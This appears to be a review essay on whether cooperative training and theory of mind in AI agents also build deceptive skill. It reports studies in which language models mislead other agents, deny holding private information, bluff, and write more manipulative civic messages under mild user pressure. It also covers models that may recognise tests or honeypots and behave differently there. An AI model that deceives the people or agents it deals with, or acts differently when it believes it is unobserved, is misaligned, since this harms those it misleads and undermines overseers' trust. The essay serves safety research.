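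Counting false statements also misses cases where true statements mislead people. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares five measures of deception with human ratings. The number of falsehoods correlated with the ratings at 0.61, while "belief misalignment", which compares what the listener comes to believe with the truth, correlated at 0.79. The study used reinforcement learning to reduce deception directly, rather than rewarding cooperation and hoping that honesty follows.

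Training a model to cooperate might not make it honest, because cooperation and honesty do not always go together even in models without special training. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Grok model cooperated only 16% of the time but had a deception rate of 0.9%, whereas a Qwen model broke 13.3% of its explicit promises. An experiment on cooperative training would therefore need to record what models tell their partners as well as what they contribute.

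## Deception observed in language models that can model others

Researchers have tested many language models for deception without first training them to cooperate. These tests can show whether models that are good at working out what others know are also good at misleading them, or more inclined to try. The models differ in size, data and training, so the tests can't identify what produced these traits.

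### Cicero and the early tests

In 2022, Meta researchers presented Cicero, a system that played the board game Diplomacy about as well as people do. Players negotiate alliances and then all move at the same time, so an ally can break a promise before anyone can react. Cicero combined a language model with a strategic planner, and its makers intended it to be largely honest. A 2024 survey by Park and colleagues found that it behaved deceptively anyway, as *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

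The dispute depends partly on what counts as deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that Park and colleagues define it as systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own. An ally who expects support and never gets it has ended up with a false belief. But a system that replans after every message could break a promise that matched its plan at the time. The messages and moves alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a promise that was false from the start. Cicero's behavior also can't show what training to cooperate contributed, since Diplomacy rewards both alliances and betrayals.

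In another early test, a short scenario described by Keller and Eisenmann, a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, whereas an older GPT-3 model failed even simple problems of this kind. In Hoodwinked, a game in which a hidden killer tries to avoid suspicion, killers controlled by GPT-4 escaped more often than those controlled by smaller models. Keller and Eisenmann say it is still unclear whether size, memorised text or newer training methods caused the improvement. Shkolnikov adds that scenarios like the burglar's include what each person knows and give the model a goal that only deception can achieve. They therefore measure whether a model can deceive, but reveal little about how likely it is to do so.

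### Opponent models in poker

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) tried to distinguish poker bluffs aimed at a particular opponent from bluffs made without considering what anyone else believes, which even a player who raises at random will sometimes make. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands of Texas Hold'em per session. Lin and Hou ran five sessions in each of four conditions, in which the agents could keep notes between hands, received advice on poker strategy, had both, or had neither. They counted a bluff as based on an opponent model if the agent bluffed because it predicted that this opponent would fold.

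| What the agents had | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and strategy advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Memory only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Strategy advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou's design can't support their conclusion that memory is both necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind. They measured theory of mind by grading the agents' notes, but didn't let agents without memory write any, so those agents would have scored zero whatever they had worked out about their opponents. Their zeros for targeted bluffing may have the same cause, because without notes there is little evidence of why an agent bluffed. Agents with neither memory nor advice made simple bluffs in more hands than agents with memory alone.

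The agents' play is better evidence, though mixed. After an agent first wrote a description of an opponent, its behaviour towards that opponent changed about twice as much as memoryless agents' behaviour did around arbitrary points in a session, but the change was not statistically significant in one test (p = 0.26). The descriptions were right about the direction of an opponent's habits only 55% of the time, no better than guessing. Agents did tend to write stronger descriptions of opponents who played more unusually (r = 0.36).

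Many of these opponent models also need not involve beliefs. One agent noted that an opponent folded under pressure at a certain stage of a hand, then raised three times with a weak hand until that opponent folded. This requires only a rule about the opponent's behaviour. Other notes considered what an opponent thought of the agent, for example that a reputation for caution would make its bluffs work. The study shows that a language model can write down such reasoning and probably use it. It provides little evidence about whether models are willing to deceive, since bluffing is a normal part of poker.

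### Guiding and misleading the same partner

Poker gives players no reason to inform each other, but Yan and colleagues' two-box game, described at the start as a template for testing deceptive skill, has an agent guide its partner in one version and mislead it in the other. The 11 vision-language models they tested mostly failed in one of two ways. Some could not turn what they knew into a clear signal. One, for example, kept changing its facial expression while its movements showed no clear direction. Others sent clear signals that had no effect. The largest model tested moved and looked towards the reward when cooperating, but its partner, a copy of the same model, barely responded.

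PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with a separate module that represents what each agent believes and wants, succeeded in both versions. Yan and colleagues scored how closely the partner's final choice followed the informed agent's movements and gaze, from −1 (always the opposite box) to 1 (always the same box). When a competing PCM-LLM ignored its partner's beliefs, it revealed where the reward was, and the score was 0.90. When it took those beliefs into account, the score fell to −0.44. Its gaze still pointed mostly towards the reward, so much of the deception may have been verbal.

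PCM-LLM uses one explicit model of a partner's beliefs both to help and to deceive, much as DeepRole used its calculations in Avalon. But its designers built that model in, so the results don't show that practice at guiding would have produced skill at misleading. Yan and colleagues also trained two of the vision-language models to imitate PCM-LLM's moves. The smaller one's success rate at misleading rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, but both became worse at guiding. The researchers suspect that imitation made the models' behaviour more variable without teaching them strategy.

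None of the vision-language models had more than 15 billion parameters, and Yan and colleagues left out commercial models because of cost and access, so the tested models' failures are weak evidence about larger systems. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models, including much more capable ones, on a text game with similar demands. In the game, characters see objects move between containers, and the characters sometimes leave the room. One character then has to name what a container holds, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before the answer, the tested model can pass without penalty, or give up half a point to tell someone something or ask a question.

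The model should tell a teammate about a change they have missed, but keep quiet if an opponent has missed it. Lying carries a half-point penalty, but it denies the other team a whole point if an opponent who knows the right answer believes the lie. So lying to that opponent is worthwhile only if it works more than half the time. Lying to an opponent who is already wrong wastes half a point.

When models answered without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while several newer ones tracked other characters' knowledge as well as the ten people Ackerman tested. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect, and some began to lie without being prompted to. They were much better at limiting their lies to situations where lying helped. Models that answered at once tended to inform whoever was about to answer, even an opponent, and reasoning helped most by stopping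 this habit.

This is the clearest evidence that the same language models can use knowledge of others' beliefs both to help a teammate and to deceive an opponent. It also fits the possibility that an agent will keep informing people out of habit. The habit was strong when these models answered immediately, but a short period of reasoning often overrode it.

### Memory and reputation in repeated Avalon

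Memory can help the targets of deception as well as deceivers. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon, in which evil players try to sabotage the good players' missions. In most of the games, the agents kept notes on one another from earlier games. In one series of 50 games, they cited past behaviour 105 times in discussion, and over the last 30 games the two players with the best reputations joined 46% more missions than the two with the worst.

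These reputations are less informative than they seem. All the players were copies of one model, so they had no lasting differences in character. The agents also wrote their notes after learning everyone's role. They described one player as "straightforward" 27 times after it played a good role and never after it played an evil one, but hindsight could explain much of that difference. Some agents warned against relying on reputation because a trusted player might have drawn an evil role this time.

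Ellawela also compared 60 games with memory and 60 without, spread evenly over groups of five to ten players. Evil won 48 games without memory and 40 with it. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but Evil would be expected to win more games with memory if memory mainly helped deceivers. Remembering partners may lower the probability that a deception succeeds, which is q in McNally and Jackson's model.

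Evil players seemed more likely to let early missions succeed to gain trust, then sabotage a later one, when the model reasoned more. This happened in 9 of 12 five-player games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort. It happened in none of the six low-effort games from the same batch as the 12, but slightly more often at medium effort than at high. With six games at each level, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Evil players also had instructions to deceive and create confusion, so the result reflects how well they deceived, not whether they chose to.

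Theory of mind can also help players catch a deceiver. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about what each Avalon player believed and, for strong suspects, what that player wanted others to believe. The best version named both evil players in 18 of 25 new games, as many as the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. Random guessing would succeed in about one game in six. In games that people had played, training improved the model's round-by-round suspicions but did not consistently improve its final verdict. The tests covered only detection, so they don't show whether the model also became a better liar, as the agents trained on hidden-role games might have.

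### Mild pressure on civic assistants

In all these games, deception is either part of the rules or an obvious way to win. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) instead examined a more ordinary kind of request, in which someone wants help with a local political dispute. Its ten scenarios covered subjects such as bike lanes, shelter sites and water restrictions, and each included four groups with a stake in the outcome and four relevant facts. Seven language models wrote arguments for one side under different instructions.

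In the open-advocacy condition, the user asked for a persuasive two-minute statement that was transparent about another group's strongest concern. In the mild-pressure condition, the user asked for the sharpest possible framing, with brief caveats and less attention to opponents' concerns. In a more blatant request, the user asked the model to make it sound as though reasonable people already agreed. Another language model then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how far it helped with manipulation, such as strategic omission or false claims of consensus.

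| Model | Manipulation, open advocacy | Manipulation, mild pressure | Manipulation, false consensus | Refused or redirected the false-consensus request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 70% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 10% |
| Qwen 3B | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0% |
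| Gemma 4B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0% |

Mild pressure raised manipulation scores by 1.17 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.37). A separate score for accurately representing opponents' concerns fell by 1.67 points. Manipulation increased in every model, including Claude Haiku, which refused every request for false consensus. A test using only those blatant requests would have rated Haiku as almost perfectly safe.

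In capability tests, the two Claude models could propose fair compromises and recognise the most manipulative of several strategies almost perfectly, yet both became more manipulative when a user asked for a sharper message. This is good evidence that what a model tends to do can differ from what it is able to do, though only for those two models, since the other five did not take the capability tests. Qwen 1.5B had the smallest rise in manipulation score, but it represented opponents poorly even when asked to be transparent, so its low score may reflect weak writing more than restraint.

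The scoring may exaggerate the effect. Shah and colleagues hid the names of the conditions from the judge but showed it the exact request, and seeing a request for brief caveats may have made the judge more likely to flag omissions. However, a keyword count also showed that answers left more out under mild pressure, with the share mentioning all four groups falling from 83% to 41%. Shah and colleagues call the study a pilot, and its ten invented scenarios can't establish how often this happens in real politics.

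It is also debatable whether the study measures the model's propensity to manipulate or the user's, since the user wanted the one-sided message and the model complied. A short instruction to identify everyone affected and avoid manipulation lowered GPT-5.4's manipulation score under mild pressure from 2.1 to 1.3. The models' behaviour thus depended heavily on what the instructions emphasised, which would matter to anyone using such scores to set policy.

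### Frontier models with private information

Casey and colleagues tested eight frontier models in a game without telling them to deceive. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth 2 points to an agent alone or 1 point each to two agents who share. Any agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room this is, and the others don't know that anyone does.

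If all four agents avoid the death room and spread out as well as they can, two each have a room to themselves and the other two share one, for an average of 1.5 points. If one agent enters the death room, the other three can each score 2. The informed agent therefore gains about half a point by keeping the secret, and the victim loses 2.5 points.

The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of the 392 games. The rate was 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly to include staying silent. By that definition, Grok was deceptive mostly because it kept quiet or accepted a plan that sent someone to the death room. The two Claude models usually went further and suggested the death room to another agent. Direct false statements were rare, and were the main form of deception in only one game.

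The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying who. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to 0%, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 100% to 18%. Fable 5 and Grok still deceived at high rates. The number of games in which the informed agent relied mainly on false statements rose from 1 to 42, nearly always because the agent denied having the information when asked. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect, substantially lowering only Claude Opus 5's rate, to 76%.

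The models were the same in these comparisons, so a difference in ability can't explain the change. Most models' willingness to deceive depended heavily on what the other agents knew and could therefore ask. The models may still behave differently outside a game. They were told in the rules to maximise their score, and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret, which could make silence seem like the expected way to play.

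Casey and colleagues also directly modified Qwen3.6-27B, which had deceived in 86% of games. Adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty lowered the rate to 0% at the strongest setting, and a form of honesty training lowered it to 6%. The researchers found no sign that either method made the model less able to play, although the honest versions got a food room to themselves much less often. A model's willingness to deceive can therefore change greatly without an obvious loss of social skill.

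### General ability as an explanation

Several studies link deception to better reasoning. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models exchange messages before playing games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. All 18 misrepresented what they would do in at least some conditions, usually more often when it benefited them. Models that reasoned better did this more often. *CoopEval* cites reports that stronger reasoners also cooperate less in mixed-motive games. In its own experiments, recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, with or without reasoning.

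We would expect these patterns even if theory of mind had no special connection with deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three requirements for strategic deception: theory of mind, the ability to pursue goals, and awareness of one's situation. A generally more capable model is likely to be better at all three. In an invented example where general ability correlates at 0.8 with theory of mind and at 0.7 with success at deception, the two skills would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 even if neither affected the other.

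Comparing more models would help only if some were unusually good or bad at theory of mind for their general ability. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) reports that reading comprehension improved across a series of openly available models without a comparable improvement in theory of mind, so it may be possible to find such models. But models from one company share data and training methods, so 18 or 28 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

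General ability also doesn't predict willingness to deceive well. In Casey and colleagues' game, the strongest of three related OpenAI models deceived in 90% of games and the middle one in 6%. Two models of similar ability may have had very different honesty training, and a company may change that training between releases.

A more direct test would alter a model's theory of mind and leave its other abilities alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that comes close. They found separate signals inside two small models for what a character believed and what was true. Changing these signals altered the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including some not used to find the signals. However, the experiment gave the models no reason to deceive.

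Researchers could make the same change in a model playing Ackerman's game. If the model became worse at both informing teammates and choosing when to lie, but could still solve mathematics problems, the two social skills would depend on the same representation of beliefs. Researchers could repeat the test on copies trained in common-payoff games to see whether cooperative training had strengthened that representation.

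## What follows for research on cooperative AI

Researchers who build cooperative agents have to decide what to train before such experiments settle the question. Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Alignment research aims instead to make a system serve the person it works for. Two systems that each serve their owner faithfully can still end up in a conflict that neither owner wanted, just as two loyal lawyers can prolong a dispute that both clients would rather settle.

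### What the field sets out to build

Dafoe and colleagues organise the field around four abilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A self-driving car, for example, has to understand whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It has to communicate to other cars that it has stopped to wait for a parking space. Another driver may let it cross a busy lane only if it can commit to not stopping there. Institutions, such as congestion charges, can leave drivers as a group better off than if each had picked the quickest route.

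Binding commitments can make cooperation possible when understanding the other agent isn't enough. Suppose Ana and Ben play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Ben gains by defecting whatever Ana does, and she may know this without being able to change it. But if she can bind herself to cooperate only if he does, he has to choose between 3 points and 1, so he cooperates.

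The same device makes threats work. Suppose Ana can destroy something worth 10 to Ben, at a loss of 1 to herself, and demands 5 to leave it alone. If she is free to change her mind, Ben can ignore her, since she would lose 1 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. If she has bound herself to carry it out, Ben does better to pay, because he loses 5 instead of 10.

Dafoe and colleagues warn that the other abilities can also serve coercion. Understanding a target's weaknesses helps anyone who wants to threaten it. An agent that learns to communicate where interests conflict has to send messages that others take as honest and recognise when others are lying, which are skills a swindler also needs. Institutions can promote obedience or serve a small group, and agents that cooperate well with each other can exclude everyone else. The researchers also suspect that competition between groups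 teaches cooperation within them well, which would make it hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to compete.

They nevertheless propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to benefit people overall. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument is less convincing for deception than for open threats. Fear of retaliation can restrain someone who makes threats, but the victim of a successful lie doesn't know there is anything to retaliate against. The gains may also be one-sided. A company can give its sales agent a better model of customers in a single update, without the customers getting any better at spotting tricks.

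The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to modern states, have tended to outdo smaller parasitic ones. That may be true over very long periods, but we can infer little from it about how much harm the parasites did in the meantime.

### Advancing some abilities faster than others

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field and has Dafoe as a trustee, calls its answer differential progress. It wants abilities that raise welfare in many settings to advance faster than abilities that also help an agent deceive, manipulate or disempower others. *Back-fire Risks*, a chapter of its online course, illustrates the idea with cars, where the number of road deaths depends partly on whether seat belts arrive before or after fast cars. The Foundation adds that hardly anyone could have predicted how important seat belts would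 be before the first accidents.

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for this policy in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a 2022 Cooperative AI Foundation seminar. They said the Foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve welfare, and that it can't know whether it is doing so without a rigorous way to measure which skills those are.

A simple measure would compare how much a training method improves cooperation with how much it improves deception, after subtracting the effect of solitary practice. Suppose a method adds 20 points on a test of cooperation and 5 on a test of deception, while solitary puzzles add 10 and 5. The method itself then adds 10 points for cooperation and none for deception. Without the subtraction, the method would seem to improve deception. Researchers would still have to judge how many points of cooperation justify one point of deception,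 which would depend on where people used the agent.

In the grant criteria in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation favours measures that separate desirable uses of an ability from undesirable ones. It also invites research into whether differential development, its own strategy, is possible at all.

### The case for holding back

According to the Foundation's course, all abilities that give an agent influence over others, such as theory of mind, commitment, punishment and opponent shaping, are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. The Foundation argues that these abilities would make a misaligned system much more dangerous, because its goals would conflict with those of the people it should serve. It therefore advises great care in advancing them until researchers are confident of solving alignment.

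Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, shows how close the good and bad uses of theory of mind can be. If a user asks for help with a tax return, a model that can infer intentions may work out whether the person wants an adviser, a completed form or a lesson about tax. A model that tracks what people already know can also leave out what they don't need to hear, but the same knowledge would let it identify omissions they wouldn't notice. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, adds that models with a better theory of mind might exploit other models or secretly collude with them.

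There is good evidence that the ability to understand other minds can serve deception as well as cooperation. Lessons about mental states led honest three-year-olds to lie, and the best models in Ackerman's game used what they knew about others both to inform teammates and to mislead opponents. The evidence that cooperative training builds this ability is much weaker. The Hanabi specialist in *MARSHAL* barely outperformed a model that had practised noughts and crosses. It is therefore possible to accept that mind-reading is dangerous without accepting that cooperative games are an important source of it.

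Caution is also warranted because getting better at deception can make an agent more willing to deceive. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably. In the earlier example using McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers could spread only if their disguise worked more than about 58% of the time, so practice that raised their success rate from 50% to 70% could make selection favour deception. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent gets no reward for lies that fail, so a small gain in skill could be enough for it to learn to lie. This would happen only if later training rewarded successful lies, as it may well do for commercial agents that negotiate or sell.

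### The reply that the skills are arriving anyway

In *Cooperative AI*, a post for beginners, a member of the Foundation's staff gives the usual reply. The writer agrees that these abilities sound dangerous but thinks that others are developing them anyway, and that the field should therefore study them and guide their development rather than advance them.

There is good evidence that AI models are developing the social cognition needed for deception. Several of the newer models Ackerman tested were about as good as people at tracking what others knew, and nothing suggests that they learned this from cooperative games. In Casey and colleagues' game, frontier models misled other agents in most rounds without special training. Refusing to study the subject would not have prevented either result.

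But this is a poor reason to speed up the development of these skills. The Cooperative AI Foundation chooses projects partly by asking whether somebody else would do the work anyway. If other developers will soon produce models that are excellent at inferring what others think, a grant to study what such models do with the skill would pass that test, but a grant to produce one slightly earlier would not.

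Understanding others also helps an agent catch deceivers. Saad and colleagues' small model, trained to reason about what Avalon players believed, identified both evil players as often as a much larger model did. Detection can also make deception less effective when the deceiver isn't caught. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, in which traders mislead others by placing orders they don't intend to carry out. A spoofing agent could adapt to evade better and better detectors, but the changes made its orders less misleading.

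However, researchers could train a narrow detector that only reads a conversation and reports its suspicions to a person, rather than an agent that negotiates, persuades or acts for itself. Such a system would have fewer opportunities to lie, but researchers would still have to check that the training had not also made it a capable liar. Nobody has done this check for Saad and colleagues' model.

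#### How far games can settle the argument

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli criticises much of the evidence that both sides might use. Models have probably read about games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and small changes in wording can alter how they play. They may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that is bad at pursuing its goals may look cooperative because it hasn't noticed how to gain by defecting.

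Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead, in five groups: motives, models of self and others, communication and commitment, response to norms, and strategic ability. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks, then study how it affects interactions between agents. For deception, this means measuring capability and propensity separately. Full games would still be useful for checking whether these properties predict the outcome.

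Tilli's worry about incompetence is now less pressing for the strongest models, since Ackerman's best ones lied mainly when lying helped them. Her other worries remain, especially for tests like Casey and colleagues', where a model may treat misleading others as part of the game. She also points out that companies will build some risky properties into their systems because those properties are profitable, and that the useful question about these is how to limit the damage.

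The two sides are closer than they appear, since the Foundation argues for caution and one of its own staff replies. They would agree that these skills should be studied and disagree mainly about particular projects, so the choice between practical measures matters more than the general argument.

### Favouring commitment and verification

Researchers could put less effort into modelling other agents and more into making promises binding and claims checkable. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that tools such as reputation systems, trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what a sensor recorded help honest agents more than deceivers. They also prefer commitments that need every party's consent. Ben would then be able to sign a contract under which both players cooperate and refuse one that allowed Ana to destroy his property. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce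 AGI conflict make a difference?* likewise lists tools for mutual transparency and conditional commitment among promising areas of work.

Verification can expose information that agents would rather hide, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose three sellers have cars worth £3,000, £6,000 and £9,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay the average, £6,000. If free inspection reports become available, the owner of the best car shows one and gets £9,000. The remaining two cars are worth £4,500 on average, so the owner of the £6,000 car shows a report too. Buyers then know that the seller without a report has the worst car.

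Off-belief learning provides some support for this option. First-level agents earned most of the points in Hanabi from the literal content of hints, so reliable information can replace a good deal of inferring what others are thinking. The information does have to be reliable, because in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, a small share of mistaken observations let selfish players win when strangers judged each other by reputation.

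Results were more mixed in Casey and colleagues' game. When all the agents knew that one of them had private information, one model stopped deceiving, but others often denied having it. Telling agents that a secret exists therefore isn't enough to prevent deception if they can't check who has it.

The main drawback of relying on contracts and verification is the loss of flexibility. In Overcooked, agents that had learned to adapt to different partners delivered soup much faster than agents trained with one partner. They could not have learned in advance from a contract that a new partner would be slow at chopping onions. Verification also requires shared infrastructure and can expose private information. Nobody can inspect an intention directly, although researchers may one day be able to check some of a model's intentions from its internal activity.

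Binding commitments can also be dangerous. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made the threat of retaliation believable by leaving little chance to stop a launch, even one that began by mistake. They also point out that ransomware would be more profitable if hackers could credibly promise to restore the data after payment. Requiring consent would not prevent this, because a victim whose files are already locked would readily agree. To protect people, the rule would also have to cover how they came to need the agreement.

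On balance, this is a good option for dealings between companies or their agents, where the parties can agree on what to check. It is less useful for an assistant that has to work out what a confused user wants.

### Training willingness as well as skill

Another option is to accept that models will understand others and train them not to abuse that understanding. The best support for this is Casey and colleagues' honesty training, which nearly eliminated one model's deception without an obvious loss of skill. In Shah and colleagues' study, even a short instruction helped.

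These results favour changing how a model uses its theory of mind over removing it. Nguyen suggests several ways to keep the useful part, including unlearning, which makes a model forget selected knowledge, and direct changes to the model's internal activity. If the same representation of beliefs supports both helping and lying, unlearning it would damage both, while changing a separate tendency towards honesty would not.

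In Ackerman's results, the models that were best at choosing whom to inform were also good at choosing when to lie. This gives little reason to expect what a commenter on the *Cooperative AI* post hopes, that building trust and lying are skills that partly exclude each other, so the AI best at one could not also be the best at the other.

Choosing rewards carefully may prevent some bad tendencies from developing. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends training environments that do not select for spite. If an agent's reward is its own score minus its partner's, cutting the partner's score from 8 to 5 earns it 3 points, even if its own score stays the same. A reward based only on its own score would give it no reason to do this. Hammond and colleagues list the effect of such relative rewards as an open question.

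Vallinder and Hughes ran an experiment in which populations of models played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. These models are now old, and the experiment measured cooperation rather than honesty, but it suggests that some models keep their tendencies under selection better than others.

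Honest agents can be at a disadvantage. In Casey and colleagues' game, the honest versions got a food room to themselves much less often. If a company's negotiating agent keeps revealing its lowest acceptable price, the company will replace or retrain it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* therefore distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism and calls for tendencies that hold up against partners who try to exploit them. An agent can refuse to reveal its price without lying about it, so honesty need not make it easy to exploit. But Casey and colleagues counted staying silent as deceptive, so a developer who used their measure as a training target might remove discretion along with lying.

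The Foundation also wants to know whether good tendencies survive further training. Researchers could give an honest model the kind of competitive sales training that El and Zou used and record how much practice it takes before the model deceives as often as one without honesty training. If the protection from honesty training disappeared almost at once, it would be of little use to anyone planning to adapt the model. Researchers could also include situations where the model can cheat without being caught, because Goodman's mimics cooperated only when they expected a partner to catch them.

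### Avoiding rewards for influence

Researchers could also stop rewarding agents for changing what others do. Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus gives an agent the same reward whether its signal helps or misleads others, and agents trained in opponent shaping learned to extort ordinary learners. The Overcooked agents also learned more about their partners when they could direct those partners.

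The strongest objection is that these methods also produce cooperation. Hammond and colleagues include influence rewards among the motives that have helped agents cooperate, and two shaping agents can push each other away from extortion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that free, non-binding messages favour cooperation, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't help it. But the option to ignore messages protects only listeners who can tell that the messages aren't helping, and a person who talks to a persuasive model once may never find out.

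An agent can learn to influence others without an explicit bonus for doing so, if influence helps it earn some other reward. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent, studied by Shearer and colleagues, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about the market. A ban on rewarding influence would not have covered this agent, because it was trained only to make a profit.

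A narrower rule would reward influence only when the other agent benefits. Alice would earn her bonus for leading Bob to the right only if he found more apples than he would have found by ignoring her. Researchers would have to estimate what he would otherwise have done, which takes extra computation and becomes harder as more agents interact. They would also need a measure of Bob's real interests, and his approval is not a safe substitute. El and Zou's simulated readers chose the messages they preferred, yet disinformation usually increased.

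In simple games, where researchers know every player's payoff, they would lose little by following this rule. For models that talk to people, researchers lack a good measure of benefit, which is a reason to avoid influence rewards altogether, at least outside controlled experiments.

### Testing cooperative models in deceptive roles

Anyone who trains a model to cooperate could also test how well it deceives. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did not report how well their trained villagers would play as wolves. Testing whether a model refuses blatantly manipulative requests isn't enough, because a model in the civic-assistant study refused every such request but still became more manipulative under mild pressure.

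Such tests cost little compared with training. Casey and colleagues played 392 games with eight models, or 49 games each. At that sample size, a measured deception rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that usually deceives from one that rarely does. Detecting smaller changes takes more games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 games before training and 350 after.

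Building good tests is harder. They need opponents that can be fooled, which rules out the equilibrium poker players in *MARSHAL*. Propensity tests also need situations that don't look like tests. Hammond and colleagues suggest "honeypots", such as a game that appears unmonitored but records whether the agent betrays its partner. A model that recognises a honeypot may behave well only there, so good behaviour in one should count as weaker evidence than betrayal.

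A model may also have a skill that it doesn't show on the first attempt. Researchers could train it briefly in the deceptive role and see how fast it improves, as in the reward-reversal test for agents that can't follow instructions. This version of the test is the most informative about transfer, but it means deliberately training a model to deceive. The researchers would have to store that copy securely or delete it, and should not use it as the starting point for a product.

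Even so, this option deserves priority for any model that people will use. Deceptive skill matters to users whether it came from Hanabi, human writing or better reasoning, and a test can reveal it without identifying its source.

### Publishing matched controls

Researchers need comparison groups to learn where the skill came from. Without the noughts-and-crosses specialist in *MARSHAL*, for example, readers could easily have credited all of the Hanabi specialist's improvement to cooperation.

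The Cooperative AI Foundation expects to fund studies of how these abilities arise only if they aim at general conclusions about cause and effect. It could make this criterion more specific by requiring comparison groups of agents trained alone and agents trained to compete, several training runs in each group, and a test of deception alongside the usual test of cooperation.

An experiment with three trained groups and five runs per group takes 15 training runs, while a demonstration takes one. A university can afford 15 runs with models of a few billion parameters but not with the largest models, and small models may not learn what large ones would. Companies could run a reduced version by giving copies of a model they have already built a short period of cooperative or solitary training. The comparison would be fair because the copies would share most of their training, but a short period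 might produce effects too small to detect.

Publishing also carries some risk, because if a game turned out to make models much better liars, others could use the paper to train one. The Cooperative AI Foundation advises researchers to consult colleagues who work on safety before carrying out or publishing risky work, because such decisions are often irreversible. In most cases, researchers could publish the scores for every group and withhold the deceptive models. They should also publish results that show no difference, because if only striking examples of transfer are published, cooperative training will look more dangerous than it is.
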